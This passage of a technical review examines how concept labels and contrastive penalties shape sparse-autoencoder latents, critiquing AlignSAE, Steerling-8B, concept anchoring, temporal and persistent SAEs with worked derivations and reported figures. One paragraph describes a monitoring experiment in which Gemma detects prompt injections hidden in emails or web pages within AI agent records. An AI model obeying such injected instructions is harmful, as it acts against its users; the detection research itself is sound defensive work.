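$$c\,v_{\text{slot}} + c\,v_{\text{free}} = c\,(v_{\text{slot}} + v_{\text{free}})$$

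to the reconstruction, so the copy is perfect for any two decoder columns that sum to $d$:

| Slot's column | Free latent's column | Effect of adding the slot's column to an activation |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ | $0$ | the concept rises by 1 |
| $d/2$ | $d/2$ | the concept rises by 0.5 |
| $0$ | $d$ | nothing happens |
| $-d$ | $2d$ | the concept falls by 1 |

The label loss doesn't involve the decoder, so it is the same in all four rows. In the third row, the slot detects the concept perfectly but is useless for steering.

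Training doesn't favour the first row either. The two latents have the same value on every input, so each step of gradient descent on the reconstruction loss changes both columns by the same vector, and the difference between them stays constant. If both start near zero, each ends up near $d/2$. If the free latent learned the concept before the slot did, no error is left to correct, and the slot's column stays at zero. A sparsity penalty adds to the loss when the duplicate latent is active, but this helps only if the penalty is large enough.

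### What decorrelation does to the decoder column

One remedy is to penalise correlation between the slot and the free latents. Take a linear code with a single slot $z$ and a perfect reconstruction, so that $h$ is $v z$ plus the free latents' contribution and a constant. If every free latent has zero covariance with $z$, then taking the covariance of both sides with $z$ leaves only one term on the right:

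$$\mathrm{Cov}(h, z) = v\,\mathrm{Var}(z), \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h, z)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)} .$$

Perfect decorrelation would leave only one possible value for the slot's column, which is its write direction. For a slot that is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, that value is $\mu_1 - \mu_0$, the difference in means, which one can calculate from labelled activations without an autoencoder.

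It would also give the slot the main weakness of the difference in means. Let the two concepts with write directions $(1,\ 0)$ and $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. A free latent that holds $c_2$ correlates with the slot for $c_1$, so the penalty counts it as leakage, although it carries nothing except its own concept. The free latent can avoid the penalty by holding $c_2 - 0.5\,c_1$ instead. The reconstruction is still perfect, because

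$$c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 = c_1\,(d_1 + 0.5\,d_2) + (c_2 - 0.5\,c_1)\,d_2 ,$$

but the slot's column is now $d_1 + 0.5\,d_2 = (1.3,\ 0.4)$, and raising the first concept by 1 raises the second by 0.5. Decorrelation gives the right column only when the slot's concept is uncorrelated with everything else in the activations.

If the free latents have the same averages with and without the concept, neither linear nor logistic regression on them can predict the concept better than a constant guess, though a nonlinear probe still might.

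### AlignSAE

Yang and colleagues use a penalty of this kind in AlignSAE. Its encoder is linear with a ReLU, and its code has one slot for each relation that a question can ask about, such as "employer", plus thousands of free latents. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\perp} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}} .$$

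The first term is the squared reconstruction error, averaged over the entries of the activation. The second is the average absolute value of the free latents. The other three are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\ln \frac{e^{z_r}}{\sum_{j \in \text{slots}} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\perp} = \sum_{j \in \text{slots}}\ \sum_{k \in \text{free}} \mathrm{Cov}(z_j, z_k)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}} = -\ln p_r(t \mid z_r),$$

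where $r$ is the relation in the question and $t$ is the first token of the answer. The alignment loss makes the right slot the largest, and $\mathcal{L}_{\perp}$ is the decorrelation penalty. In the answer loss, $p_r$ is a small network, one for each relation, that has to guess the answer from the value of the right slot alone.

The sparsity term barely discourages the free latents from duplicating the concept. It averages over 10,000 free latents, so a duplicate with the value 1 adds only 0.0000001 to the loss, whereas a squared error of 1 in the activation adds about 0.0013. The decorrelation penalty therefore has to keep the concept out of the free latents.

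The free latents can lower that penalty while still encoding the concept. The main text of the paper defines the penalty with correlations, but the detailed formula, given above, uses covariances, which depend on scale. If a free latent shrinks to a tenth of its size and its decoder column grows tenfold, the reconstruction and the correlation stay the same, but the squared covariance falls to a hundredth of its value. The loss doesn't penalize long decoder columns, and Yang and colleagues turned off weight decay, which would have limited their length.

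The answer loss is also poorly suited to a slot that should represent one thing. It requires a single number to indicate which of 341 universities a person attended, so the size of the number in the "university" slot depends on the university as well as on whether the question asks for one. In practice, the number provides little information about the answer. The answer loss ends at about 3.4, which is as uncertain as a choice among 30 equally likely tokens. Yang and colleagues say this loss guarantees that each slot predicts the actual answer, but a loss of 3.4 is too high to support that claim.

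Training starts with 100 epochs of reconstruction, followed by 500 epochs with all the losses. By the argument about duplicates, this order looks risky. When the labels arrive, the free latents already carry everything, and a slot's column has little to learn until the decorrelation penalty drives the concept out of them. Yang and colleagues compared it with using all the losses from the start. The first stage lowered the reconstruction error from 0.041 to 0.026 and the decorrelation loss from 0.53 to 0.38, and it made the free latents much less redundant. Accuracy on held-out questions was slightly lower with the first stage, at 0.954 compared with 0.970, and the comparison doesn't include steering. (The paper also gives total losses of 3.34 without the first stage and 1.86 with it. With the stated weights, the components add up to only about 1.77 and 1.81.)

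### Six relations in GPT-2

For the main test, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on biographies of 1,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They then froze the model and trained AlignSAE on its activations at the last token of questions about these facts. Each of these six relations had two question wordings for training, such as "Where was X born?", and two new ones for testing, such as "What is X's birth city?"

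| | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal accuracy, test questions | 0.238 | 1.000 |
| Diagonal accuracy, unseen wordings | 0.165 | 0.912 |
| Swap success | 0.040 | 0.847 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.000065 | 0.074 |

Chance is 0.167 for diagonal accuracy, so the slots at layer 0 barely work. This is probably because every question ends with a question mark, and at layer 0 the model has had little opportunity to bring information from the earlier words to that token. A slot can't read information that hasn't reached the token, whatever loss it is trained with. The reconstruction error is more than 1,000 times higher at layer 6, which Yang and colleagues interpret as a trade-off for interpretable slots. But they don't divide the error by the size of the activations, which usually grow from layer to layer in GPT-2, so the comparison between layers isn't very informative.

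Swaps worked best in layers 5 to 8. In one example, the model correctly answered a question about a person's birth date with "24, March, 1964". After Yang and colleagues added twice the column of the "university" slot to the activation, it answered "Wesleyan University", the correct university for that person. At layer 6, exact matches fell from 85% at strength 2 to 23% at strength 10, but answers of the right type fell only from about 96% to 87%. This makes sense if the column determines which kind of fact the model retrieves and the rest of the activation determines whose, because too large a column would then overwhelm the information about the person.

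The abstract gives a swap success of 94.8%, as does the text in several places, but the tables give 84.7%. The detailed failure counts agree with the tables, so 84.7% is the figure to use.

To look for side effects, Yang and colleagues steered the model while it continued neutral openings such as "Once upon a time". Adding the column for "major" made the text begin with "French" and then continue as a biography. A language model rated fluency at 2.1 out of 5 with steering and 2.0 without, and coherence at 1.1 with steering and 1.0 without. They conclude that steering preserves quality, but the unsteered text was already at the bottom of the coherence scale, so the coherence rating could not have shown any damage from steering.

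They also trained 91 slots on relations from FB15K, a collection of facts about real entities, with at most 90 entities per relation. Diagonal accuracy was 95.6%. On unseen wordings and people, the right slot was the largest 75.7% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. This is good evidence that the slots can scale as detectors. They ran no swap tests with 91 relations, so it is unknown whether the slots' decoder columns also work at that scale.

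The answer loss may partly explain why the MIG for the six relations is so far below the 0.93 that perfect slots would score. This loss makes the right slot's value larger for some answers than for others, and the wrong slots only have to stay below it, so the same value can appear in the right slot for one person and in a wrong slot for another. According to the abstract, AlignSAE improves disentanglement by a factor of "9–∞". The infinity comes from dividing 0.173 by the plain SAE's score of 0.000, and the 9 comes from a task with 20 relations, where AlignSAE scored 0.035 and the plain SAE scored 0.004.

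### Removing one loss at a time

If duplicates in the free latents are the problem, then removing the decorrelation penalty should leave the slots good at detection and bad at steering. This is roughly what happened when Yang and colleagues left out each of the three added losses in turn:

| Loss removed | Diagonal accuracy, training wordings | Diagonal accuracy, unseen wordings | Swap success | Best strength |
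|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.912 | 0.847 | 2 |
| Decorrelation | 0.711 | 0.689 | 0.046 | 10 |
| Alignment | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.053 | 0.1 |
| Answer prediction | 0.177 | 0.172 | 0.720 | 100 |

Without decorrelation, swaps work no better than they do without any alignment, as one would expect if most of the write direction had stayed in the free latents.

This explanation doesn't fit the results perfectly. A duplicate would not affect the slot's own predictions, but accuracy on the training wordings also fell from 1.000 to 0.711, so removing the penalty evidently changed more than the decoder columns.

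The paper lacks two measurements that would settle this question. The first is the accuracy of a probe that predicts the relation from the free latents alone. The second is the effect of steering with the slot's column plus the columns of the free latents that correlate with it. If the free latents' columns contain the missing part of the write direction, steering with the combined vector should work.

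The last row of the table is the hardest to explain. The alignment loss trains the slots on exactly this task, so removing a different loss should not reduce accuracy to chance, least of all on the training wordings. Yang and colleagues offer no explanation. Perhaps the slots died. A slot that is zero on every input has no covariance with anything, so the decorrelation penalty favours it, and because of the ReLU it gets no gradient that could revive it. The answer loss might prevent this by rewarding slots that vary. But the slots would have to have learned their columns before dying, since swaps still succeeded 72% of the time at a strength of 100. (The paper also gives two values for the full method's accuracy on unseen wordings, 0.912 in the tables and 0.891 in the text.)

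### Questions with two relations

The second task uses questions such as "Who is the friend of the report of Avery?", with 20 relations among 60 people. The model has to name the intermediate person first and then the final one, who is Dominic Gerald in this example. Yang and colleagues trained the slots separately for the two steps, so that the first relation's slot is active when the model produces the first name and the second relation's slot is active when it produces the second. They also increased the number of free latents to 100,000.

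Despite perfect diagonal accuracy at both steps, swaps succeeded at most 7.86% of the time, at a strength of about 50. A plain SAE with the same architecture succeeded 1.5–2.7% of the time, close to the 1.7% expected from naming one of the 60 people at random. This may be weak evidence about plain SAEs, because the paper doesn't explain how their latents were matched to relations, and we would expect arbitrary latents to fail.

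AlignSAE's advantage over the plain SAE is 4× in one figure caption and 2.9× in an appendix. Both could be right, because 7.86% is 2.9 times the plain SAE's best result, while the caption refers to a strength of 50, where the plain SAE may have been at about 2%.

The other baseline was a linear probe that identified the relation with nearly 100% accuracy. To swap relations, Yang and colleagues subtracted the probe's weights for the original relation and added those for the new one:

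$$h' = h - \alpha\, w_{\text{old}} + \alpha\, w_{\text{new}} .$$

Steering with the probe's weights worked less well than AlignSAE, but those weights are trained to detect a relation, not to change it. The obvious baseline is to steer with the difference in mean activations between questions with the new relation and questions with the old one, which should be close to a decorrelated slot's decoder column. Without that baseline, the experiment doesn't show that the autoencoder is needed.

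Yang and colleagues also trained AlignSAE on GPT-2 checkpoints from different points in training on this task. At the first step, diagonal accuracy rose from 38% at epoch 10 to 100% at epoch 40, while GPT-2's accuracy on new questions rose only later. The slots could therefore identify a relation before the model could use it reliably, which is another way detection can precede control.

### Known and unknown concepts

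*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which Guide Labs published in August 2026, deals with leakage while the language model itself is learning. Its model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and generates text by filling in masked tokens. Its concept module splits the final hidden state $h$ as follows:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat u = \sum_j u_j U_j .$$

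Each $k_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 for one of more than 33,000 known concepts, and $K_i$ is that concept's write direction. An automatic annotator supplied the labels. The $u_j$ are the equivalent for about three times as many unknown concepts, which have no labels. Because $\varepsilon$ is the remainder, the sum is correct even when the other two parts are inaccurate. A known concept can therefore leak into $\hat u$, $\varepsilon$, or both.

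Two losses work against this. The first trains $\hat u$ to match $h$ minus the contribution that the known concepts would make if their values were equal to the labels, so the target for the unknown part leaves out what the known part ought to explain. The second is an independence loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}} = \frac{1}{d^2 (n-1)}\, \lVert \Psi^\top \Phi \rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $n$ is the number of masked tokens in a batch, $d$ is now the number of dimensions of $h$, and the rows of $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ are the values of $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ for each token after subtracting their averages. The loss is large if entries of $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ rise and fall together.

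This loss closes the loophole in AlignSAE's penalty because it compares what the two groups of latents contribute to the hidden state. Shrinking $u_j$ and lengthening $U_j$ leaves $\hat u$ unchanged, so it doesn't reduce the loss. But there are far more known concepts than dimensions, so a single $k_i$ can correlate with $\hat u$ while other concepts cancel the effect in the sum. The loss also doesn't keep one known concept out of another's latent.

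Leakage can also go in the other direction. If information about gender helps to predict the next word, the language-modelling loss may push that information into the latent for "sports". To limit this, Guide Labs replaced the predicted values of known concepts with their labels when computing the output. It did this every time at the start of pretraining and at random half the time later on. It then reduced the rate to zero during a final phase called mid-training, because labels aren't available when the model is in use.

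The independence loss stayed low for most of pretraining, then rose sharply in the last third, peaked at about 2.7 and finished at 1.907. Guide Labs attributes the rise to two schedules that reached their most difficult stages at the same time. By then, one masked most of the input and the other made the model rely more on its own predicted concepts. There had been no sign of the rise in small trial runs.

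For mid-training, they added a second term that also makes $\varepsilon$ independent of $\hat k$, and gave each term half the original weight. The independence loss, still measured between $\hat k$ and $\hat u$, fell to 1.546. They credit the new loss for this, but they also brought back lighter masking, limited the number of active concepts, put more pressure on $\varepsilon$ and changed the training data, any of which could have contributed.

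More broadly, the paper reports that independence improves with scale. It fits two curves to the results of smaller models and extrapolates them to Steerling-8B. The curve based on total compute predicted a loss of 2.16, so the actual loss of 1.55 looks better than expected. The curve based on model size and amount of data fitted the smaller models better, but it predicted 0.62, which makes the same result look much worse than expected. The loss also depends on the size of the vectors, so a model with smaller contributions gets a lower value even if its concepts are no better separated. I don't think we can rely much on these numbers as a measure of disentanglement.

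The pretrained model's concept module also failed to detect some concepts when the model was steered toward them. Guide Labs added a concept's write direction to the hidden states at several layers, and for roughly a third of the less frequent concepts, $k_i$ stayed near zero at every strength. Pretraining had not trained the module to detect a concept from its write direction. Guide Labs therefore injected concept directions during mid-training, with one loss for detecting the injected concept and another for producing words that express it. The average presence of the target concept in steered text rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06, both on a scale from 0 to 2.

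### Reserving an axis in advance

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, choose a concept's axis before training and need very few labels. They tested the idea on a small autoencoder that compresses colours, given as amounts of red, green and blue, into four or five latents. It works on colours directly and not on another network's activations. The encoder scales every code $z$ to length 1, and the loss for an input with the label "red" is

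$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = 1 - z \cdot v, \qquad v = (1, 0, 0, 0),$$

which is zero when the code lies exactly on the first axis. Another term pushes all codes apart, so that they don't crowd into one region.

Fixing the latent vector's length at 1 has part of the effect of a decorrelation penalty. If the first latent is 1, all the others must be zero, so pure red can't also be encoded in another latent. The drawback, which isn't apparent with colours, is that an input with two concepts at full strength can't have a value of 1 in both latents. For example, a sentence can be both very toxic and very formal, but if the two concepts share the length equally, each latent is only 0.71.

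On average, 83 of the 96,064 training samples had the label, or about 0.09%. The supervision was less sparse than it looks, because the samples were drawn repeatedly from a grid of only 512 colours. Pure red would come up about 188 times and get the label about 15 times.

With the anchor loss alone, Fraser and Wielopolski could suppress red by removing the part of a code that points toward $v$. The error for red rose to 0.28, close to the 0.25 that one would expect if red came out as medium grey, and the other colours in their comparison were unaffected. Permanently deleting the first latent was less selective:

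| Deleting the first latent | Error for red | Error for cyan | Error for lime and purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor loss only | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Anchor loss and repulsion | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Cyan is the opposite of red, and the autoencoder had put it at the negative end of the same axis. Suppression spared it because it acts only on codes that point toward red, whereas deletion removes both ends. To clear the axis, Fraser and Wielopolski added repulsion terms that apply to every input and need no labels:

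$$\max(0,\ z \cdot v) \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_1^2 .$$

Only the second term moves cyan, since it also penalises negative values. Both terms also push red away, so their weights have to change during training. Repulsion starts strong to empty the axis, then fades while the anchor loss pulls red into the emptied space. Fraser and Wielopolski found no fixed weights that worked well.

The table shows results from the most selective of the best models among 60 training runs. Across all runs, selectivity was less consistent for deletion than for suppression. The $R^2$ between a colour's error and its similarity to red was 0.86 ± 0.15 for deletion and 0.95 ± 0.02 for suppression.

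Repulsion keeps other concepts out of the slot, while AlignSAE's decorrelation penalty is meant to keep the slot's concept out of the free latents. Deleting a concept cleanly requires both. In a language model, later layers could also bypass the reserved axis by recovering the concept from earlier tokens or through the residual stream. Fraser and Wielopolski list this as an open question, along with how many labels a more abstract concept would need and how many anchors a model can have before they interfere with each other.

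## What can a contrastive penalty separate?

A contrastive penalty uses pairs of inputs instead of concept labels. It pulls together the codes of matched inputs, such as neighbouring tokens in a text, and pushes apart the codes of unmatched inputs. The latents that the penalty covers then come to encode whatever the matched inputs share. The penalty can move a text's topic into one block of latents, but it can't give each topic its own latent.

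### The InfoNCE loss

The most common contrastive penalty is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced in 2018. Take a batch of $N$ matched pairs, with codes $z_i$ and $z_i'$ for the two members of pair $i$. InfoNCE turns the batch into a multiple-choice test: given $z_i$, which of $z_1', \dots, z_N'$ is its match? A softmax over the similarities gives each candidate a probability, and the loss is the cross-entropy for the right answer:

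$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \frac{\exp\big(s(z_i, z_i')/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\big(s(z_i, z_j')/\tau\big)}, \qquad s(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

Here $s$ is cosine similarity, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose that a batch of three pairs has these similarities, with the matches on the diagonal:

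| | $z_1'$ | $z_2'$ | $z_3'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| $z_2$ | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| $z_3$ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

With $\tau = 1$, the right answer in the top row gets a probability of $e^{0.9}/(e^{0.9} + e^{0.2} + e^{0.1}) = 0.51$ and a loss of 0.67. The other rows have losses of 0.97 and 0.77, so the average is 0.80, compared with $\ln 3 = 1.10$ for guessing. With $\tau = 0.1$, the average falls to 0.12, and about 95% of the loss comes from the middle row, where a wrong candidate has a similarity of 0.5, close to the right one's 0.6. A low temperature therefore gives more weight in training to the pairs that are easiest to confuse.

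To see what the codes should contain, suppose that the match of an input $x$ comes from the distribution $p(x' \mid x)$ and the other candidates come from $p(x')$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate $j$ is the match is

$$\frac{r_j}{\sum_k r_k}, \qquad r_j = \frac{p(x_j' \mid x)}{p(x_j')} .$$

The loss is lowest when the softmax equals these probabilities, which requires $e^{s/\tau}$ to be proportional to $r_j$. A property of the input is therefore useful only if it makes some candidates more likely matches than others. For example, if matched tokens come from the same text, the topic is very useful, but the language is useless if every text in the batch is in English.

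### Rotating a block of latents

Let $R$ be any rotation of a block of latents, so that $R^\top R = I$. Then

$$(Rz) \cdot (Rz') = z^\top R^\top R\, z' = z \cdot z' ,$$

and the lengths of the codes don't change either. Every similarity in the batch stays the same, and so does the loss. For example, $(1,\ 0)$ and $(0.8,\ 0.6)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Turning both by 45 degrees gives $(0.707,\ 0.707)$ and $(0.141,\ 0.990)$, whose similarity is also 0.8. If the decoder columns of the block turn with it, the reconstruction doesn't change, as in the general rotation argument.

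However, a rotation that mixes latents inside the block with latents outside it can change the loss. If the block holds the topic and a latent outside it holds the part of speech, mixing the two puts the part of speech into the block. This usually raises the loss by making neighbouring tokens less similar there. So InfoNCE can determine which block holds a factor, but not the axes within the block.

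A block also needs more than one latent. The cosine similarity of two numbers is 1 if they have the same sign and −1 if they don't, whatever their sizes, so it provides no gradient to shape a concept slot with only one latent.

In an SAE, ReLU rules out most rotations because they would make some latents negative. If the codes fill the whole nonnegative region, the only rotations left are those that reorder the latents. A rotation that keeps every nonnegative code nonnegative can't have negative entries, so its columns can be at right angles only if no two of them are nonzero in the same row. But ReLU and sparsity determine these axes without any contribution from the contrastive penalty, and they have the same drawbacks here as in any SAE.

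Theorems about contrastive learning have much the same limit. In 2016 Hyvärinen and Morioka studied networks trained to classify which segment of a recording a sample came from. They proved that if the statistics of independent sources vary enough between segments, the network recovers a function of each source, such as its square, up to a linear mixing that linear ICA then has to undo. Zimmermann and colleagues showed in 2021 that, with unlimited data, minimising the contrastive loss InfoNCE recovers the true factors up to a rotation or reflection, even if the inputs depend on them nonlinearly. They assumed that the factors are spread evenly over a sphere and that matched inputs have nearby factors, with no direction favoured. One can fix the axes as well by assuming that only a few factors change much between matched inputs, as Klindt and colleagues did for video in 2020, and this is the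 idea behind sparsity on paired differences.

### Temporal sparse autoencoders

Neighbouring tokens are the easiest pairs to obtain, since every text contains them. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) use them to address the common complaint that many SAE latents respond to trivial patterns, such as "The" at the start of a sentence. They assume that a token's activation depends on high-level variables, such as topic and intent, and on low-level ones, such as grammatical form. In their model, the high-level variables barely change from token to token and approximately determine the activation on their own, while the low-level variables supply the rest.

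Their temporal SAE (T-SAE) reserves the first 20% of its latents for high-level content. Let $z_H$ be these latents and $D_H$ their decoder columns, and let $z$ and $D$ stand for all the latents and columns. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - D_H z_H - b \rVert^2 + \lVert h - D z - b \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} .$$

The first two terms are a nested reconstruction, taken from an earlier design called the Matryoshka SAE. One trains the high-level latents to reconstruct the activation by themselves, and the other trains all the latents to reconstruct it together. The contrastive term applies InfoNCE to the high-level latents of each token and the token before it. It runs in both directions, matching each token to its predecessor and each predecessor to its successor. The wrong candidates come from the other pairs in the shuffled batch. Without them, the high-level latents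 could satisfy the penalty by being constant.

The low-level latents have no penalty of their own, and nothing in the loss prevents them from encoding the topic too. The nested reconstruction makes this less likely, because encoding the topic improves reconstruction less once $z_H$ has accounted for it. But the nested reconstruction also works against the contrastive term, because the high-level latents reconstruct better if they contain the grammar that the contrastive term is meant to keep out.

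That term is also rather weak because it has no temperature, which is equivalent to setting $\tau = 1$. Cosine similarities between nonnegative codes lie between 0 and 1, so in a batch of 1,000 pairs, the loss in each direction falls only from 6.91 for constant codes to 5.91 for perfect codes, which have a similarity of 1 for matches and 0 for everything else. With $\tau = 0.1$, perfect codes would have a loss of 0.04. Bhalla and colleagues note that for sparse codes the loss is roughly linear in the similarities, and they suggest a linear version as a possible replacement.

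The T-SAEs were trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents, an average of 20 active per token, and $\alpha = 1$. One baseline was an ordinary SAE with the same BatchTopK sparsity rule. The other was a Matryoshka SAE with the same 20–80 split. The Matryoshka SAE is the more informative comparison because it is in effect a T-SAE without the contrastive term.

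| Model and SAE | Variance explained | Latents in use | Roughness, high-level latents | Roughness, low-level latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, T-SAE | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pythia, Matryoshka | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Pythia, BatchTopK | 0.95 | 0.84 | – | – |
| Gemma, T-SAE | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma, Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Gemma, BatchTopK | 0.76 | 0.66 | – | – |

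Roughness is the largest jump in a latent between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation, averaged over active latents. (Bhalla and colleagues call this measure smoothness, although lower values are smoother.) The contrastive term barely worsens reconstruction. It makes the high-level latents smoother and the low-level ones rougher, but average roughness over all latents hardly changes. It is 0.12 for both nested SAEs on Pythia, and 0.13 compared with 0.14 on Gemma. This suggests that the penalty mostly sorts slow and fast content into different blocks and doesn't make the whole code slower.

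### Meaning, context and syntax

Bhalla and colleagues tested what the latents contain by training probes on the last 20 tokens of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The probes predicted the question's subject (meaning), which question the token came from (context), and the token's part of speech (syntax). Whether they used one to 20 latents or the full code, the probes predicted meaning and context clearly better with the T-SAE than with either baseline, and predicted syntax as well or slightly worse. The pattern was the same on two other datasets.

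The gain in context is close to what the loss trains, since codes that are similar within a text and different between texts make it easy to recognise which question a token came from. The subject labels are a better test because the T-SAE isn't trained to give similar codes to two different biology questions.

Probes on each block show that the separation is incomplete. Meaning and context are easier to recover from the high-level block, but syntax can be recovered about equally well from both. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to the nested reconstruction. In the Matryoshka SAE, the first block accounted for almost all of the probe performance on all three tasks, although it too has only 20% of the latents. The T-SAE therefore keeps meaning out of the low-level block more successfully than it keeps syntax out of the high-level one.

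Changing the pairs or the split on Pythia moved the accuracy of probes on five latents as follows:

| Change to the T-SAE | Meaning | Context | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair each token with a random earlier one | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| 50% high-level latents | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| 10% high-level latents | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Pull matched codes together, but don't push others apart | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

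The top row supports the derivation of InfoNCE. Tokens further apart share less grammar but still come from the same text, so the latents become better at identifying the text, though not its subject. The penalty separates features that persist through a text from those that don't, and the persistent features include writing style, formatting and language as well as meaning.

(The T-SAE also doesn't reduce feature absorption. Its absorption fraction was 0.24, compared with 0.22 for the Matryoshka SAE, with large standard deviations. Bhalla and colleagues write that it had fewer split features, but their table gives 2.19 for the T-SAE and 1.96 for the Matryoshka SAE.)

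### A preference dataset and steering

As a practical test, Bhalla and colleagues compared average latent values on the chosen and rejected answers in Anthropic's helpful–harmless dataset, which people labelled to train safer chatbots. On 1,000 pairs from the harmlessness part, latents for "crime and malicious activities" and "violent or aggressive behavior descriptions" were more active in the rejected answers, as hoped. Latents for "legal and formal language", "quotes and speech" and "transition words and phrases" were also more active there.

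The reason was length. Rejected answers averaged 49.2 tokens and chosen ones 37.8. When one answer complied with a harmful request and the other was short and irrelevant, raters preferred the short one. A model trained on these labels might learn that brief or irrelevant answers are safe. The Matryoshka SAE instead surfaced latents such as "specific bicycle components".

This finding is useful, though counting tokens would have revealed the length difference without an SAE. The T-SAE gave a reason to look for it. Its list was also noisy, since the latent with the largest difference was labelled "varied text concepts" and the top 15 included "the word the" and "phone numbers".

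To test steering, Bhalla and colleagues raised about 30 latents in Gemma 2 2B to a range of values, and a larger language model graded whether the output contained the concept and whether it was coherent. T-SAE latents gave a better trade-off between the two than latents from two Matryoshka SAEs, one of them a strong public model. With a latent for medical case reports at its highest setting, steering with the T-SAE still produced a passable description of a patient, while steering with the Matryoshka SAE produced a string of digits. The researchers attribute this to the T-SAE latents changing slowly over a text. Steering holds a latent at a high value throughout the text, which is normal for a latent that tracks a topic but not for one that tracks a single word. The explanation is plausible, but judging by their index numbers, seven of the steered T-SAE latents belong to the low-level block,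 so the experiment doesn't test only slow latents.

### A timescale for each latent

The T-SAE's designers have to decide in advance how many latents are slow, and they allow only two speeds. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let each latent learn its own speed and use no contrastive penalty. The encoder computes sparse values $a_j^{(t)}$ for token $t$ as usual, but the decoder reads a running average of them:

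$$u_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\, u_j^{(t-1)} + (1 - \lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)} .$$

The persistence $\lambda_j$ is a trained number between 0 and 0.999. With $\lambda_j = 0$, the latent depends only on the current token. With $\lambda_j = 0.9$, a value halves after about 7 tokens, and with $\lambda_j = 0.99$, after about 69. Reconstruction is the only training signal for $\lambda_j$, so $\lambda_j$ rises if carrying an old value forward helps to reconstruct later activations.

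Before building this, Luo and colleagues checked that ordinary SAE latents carry information about later activations. After a latent fired, later activations stayed shifted along its decoder column for a while, and the shift faded more slowly in real documents than in sequences of sentences from unrelated documents. Past latent values also helped to reconstruct later activations, but only when those values came from the same document.

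Different speeds also restrict rotations, which InfoNCE doesn't do. Let $\Lambda$ be the diagonal matrix of the persistences. Rotating the latents by $R$ and rotating the decoder to match leaves the reconstruction of every sequence unchanged only if $R^\top \Lambda R = \Lambda$, which requires $R$ to mix only latents with the same $\lambda_j$. If $R$ mixed a slow and a fast latent, their proportions in the mixture would change as the fast one faded. Luo and colleagues don't make this argument, and it doesn't help much for most of the dictionary, because most latents were fast and had similar persistences. Sparsity still has to fix the axes among those latents.

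On the same two models, with 16,384 latents, the persistent SAE explained 0.93 of the variance for Pythia and 0.73 for Gemma. BatchTopK explained 0.94 and 0.73, and a retrained T-SAE explained 0.93 and 0.70. The slowest 1% of the persistent SAE's latents were much smoother than any other group, but a running average is smooth by construction, so that isn't a finding about the model. These slowest latents were also harder to describe, with automatic interpretability scores of 0.84 on Pythia and 0.79 on Gemma, compared with 0.93 and 0.89 for the fastest half.

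Luo and colleagues joined MMLU questions from different subjects and trained probes to identify the current subject. Choosing latents by persistence, slowest first, worked almost as well as choosing them with the subject labels. In the T-SAE, by contrast, the high-level and low-level blocks didn't differ clearly in how long their signals lasted. The retrained T-SAE on Pythia had rougher high-level latents (0.18) than low-level ones (0.11). Bhalla and colleagues found the reverse, and nobody has explained the difference.

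In a monitoring test, Gemma read records of an AI agent at work, some of which contained a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in an email or web page. All the attacks had failed, so a probe couldn't rely on the agent's bad behaviour to detect them. Fast latents and ordinary SAE latents detected the injection best right after it appeared, but their accuracy fell towards chance over the next 350 tokens. The slow latents kept a clearer signal, partly because they contain values from earlier tokens and can reveal an injection that the network no longer represents at the current token. The other methods use only one token at a time. To test whether the slow latents' directions also influence the monitor, Luo and colleagues steered Gemma with them as it answered whether an injection had occurred. These directions had the largest effect on its answer at every distance from the injection.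 The test provides no evidence about the agent, which was a different model.

### Video frames

*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) extended the idea from tokens to video. The main test used DINOv2, an image model that splits each frame into 256 patches, on 10,000 clips of people handling objects. The SAE had 6,144 latents, with 64 active for each patch.

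An ordinary SAE produced a code that was less steady over time than the activations it came from. The correlation of a feature with itself one frame later fell from 0.435 to 0.277, because a slight change in the picture can change which latents are in the top 64. A latent for a hand pushing an object may fire in one frame, stop in the next and fire again two frames later.

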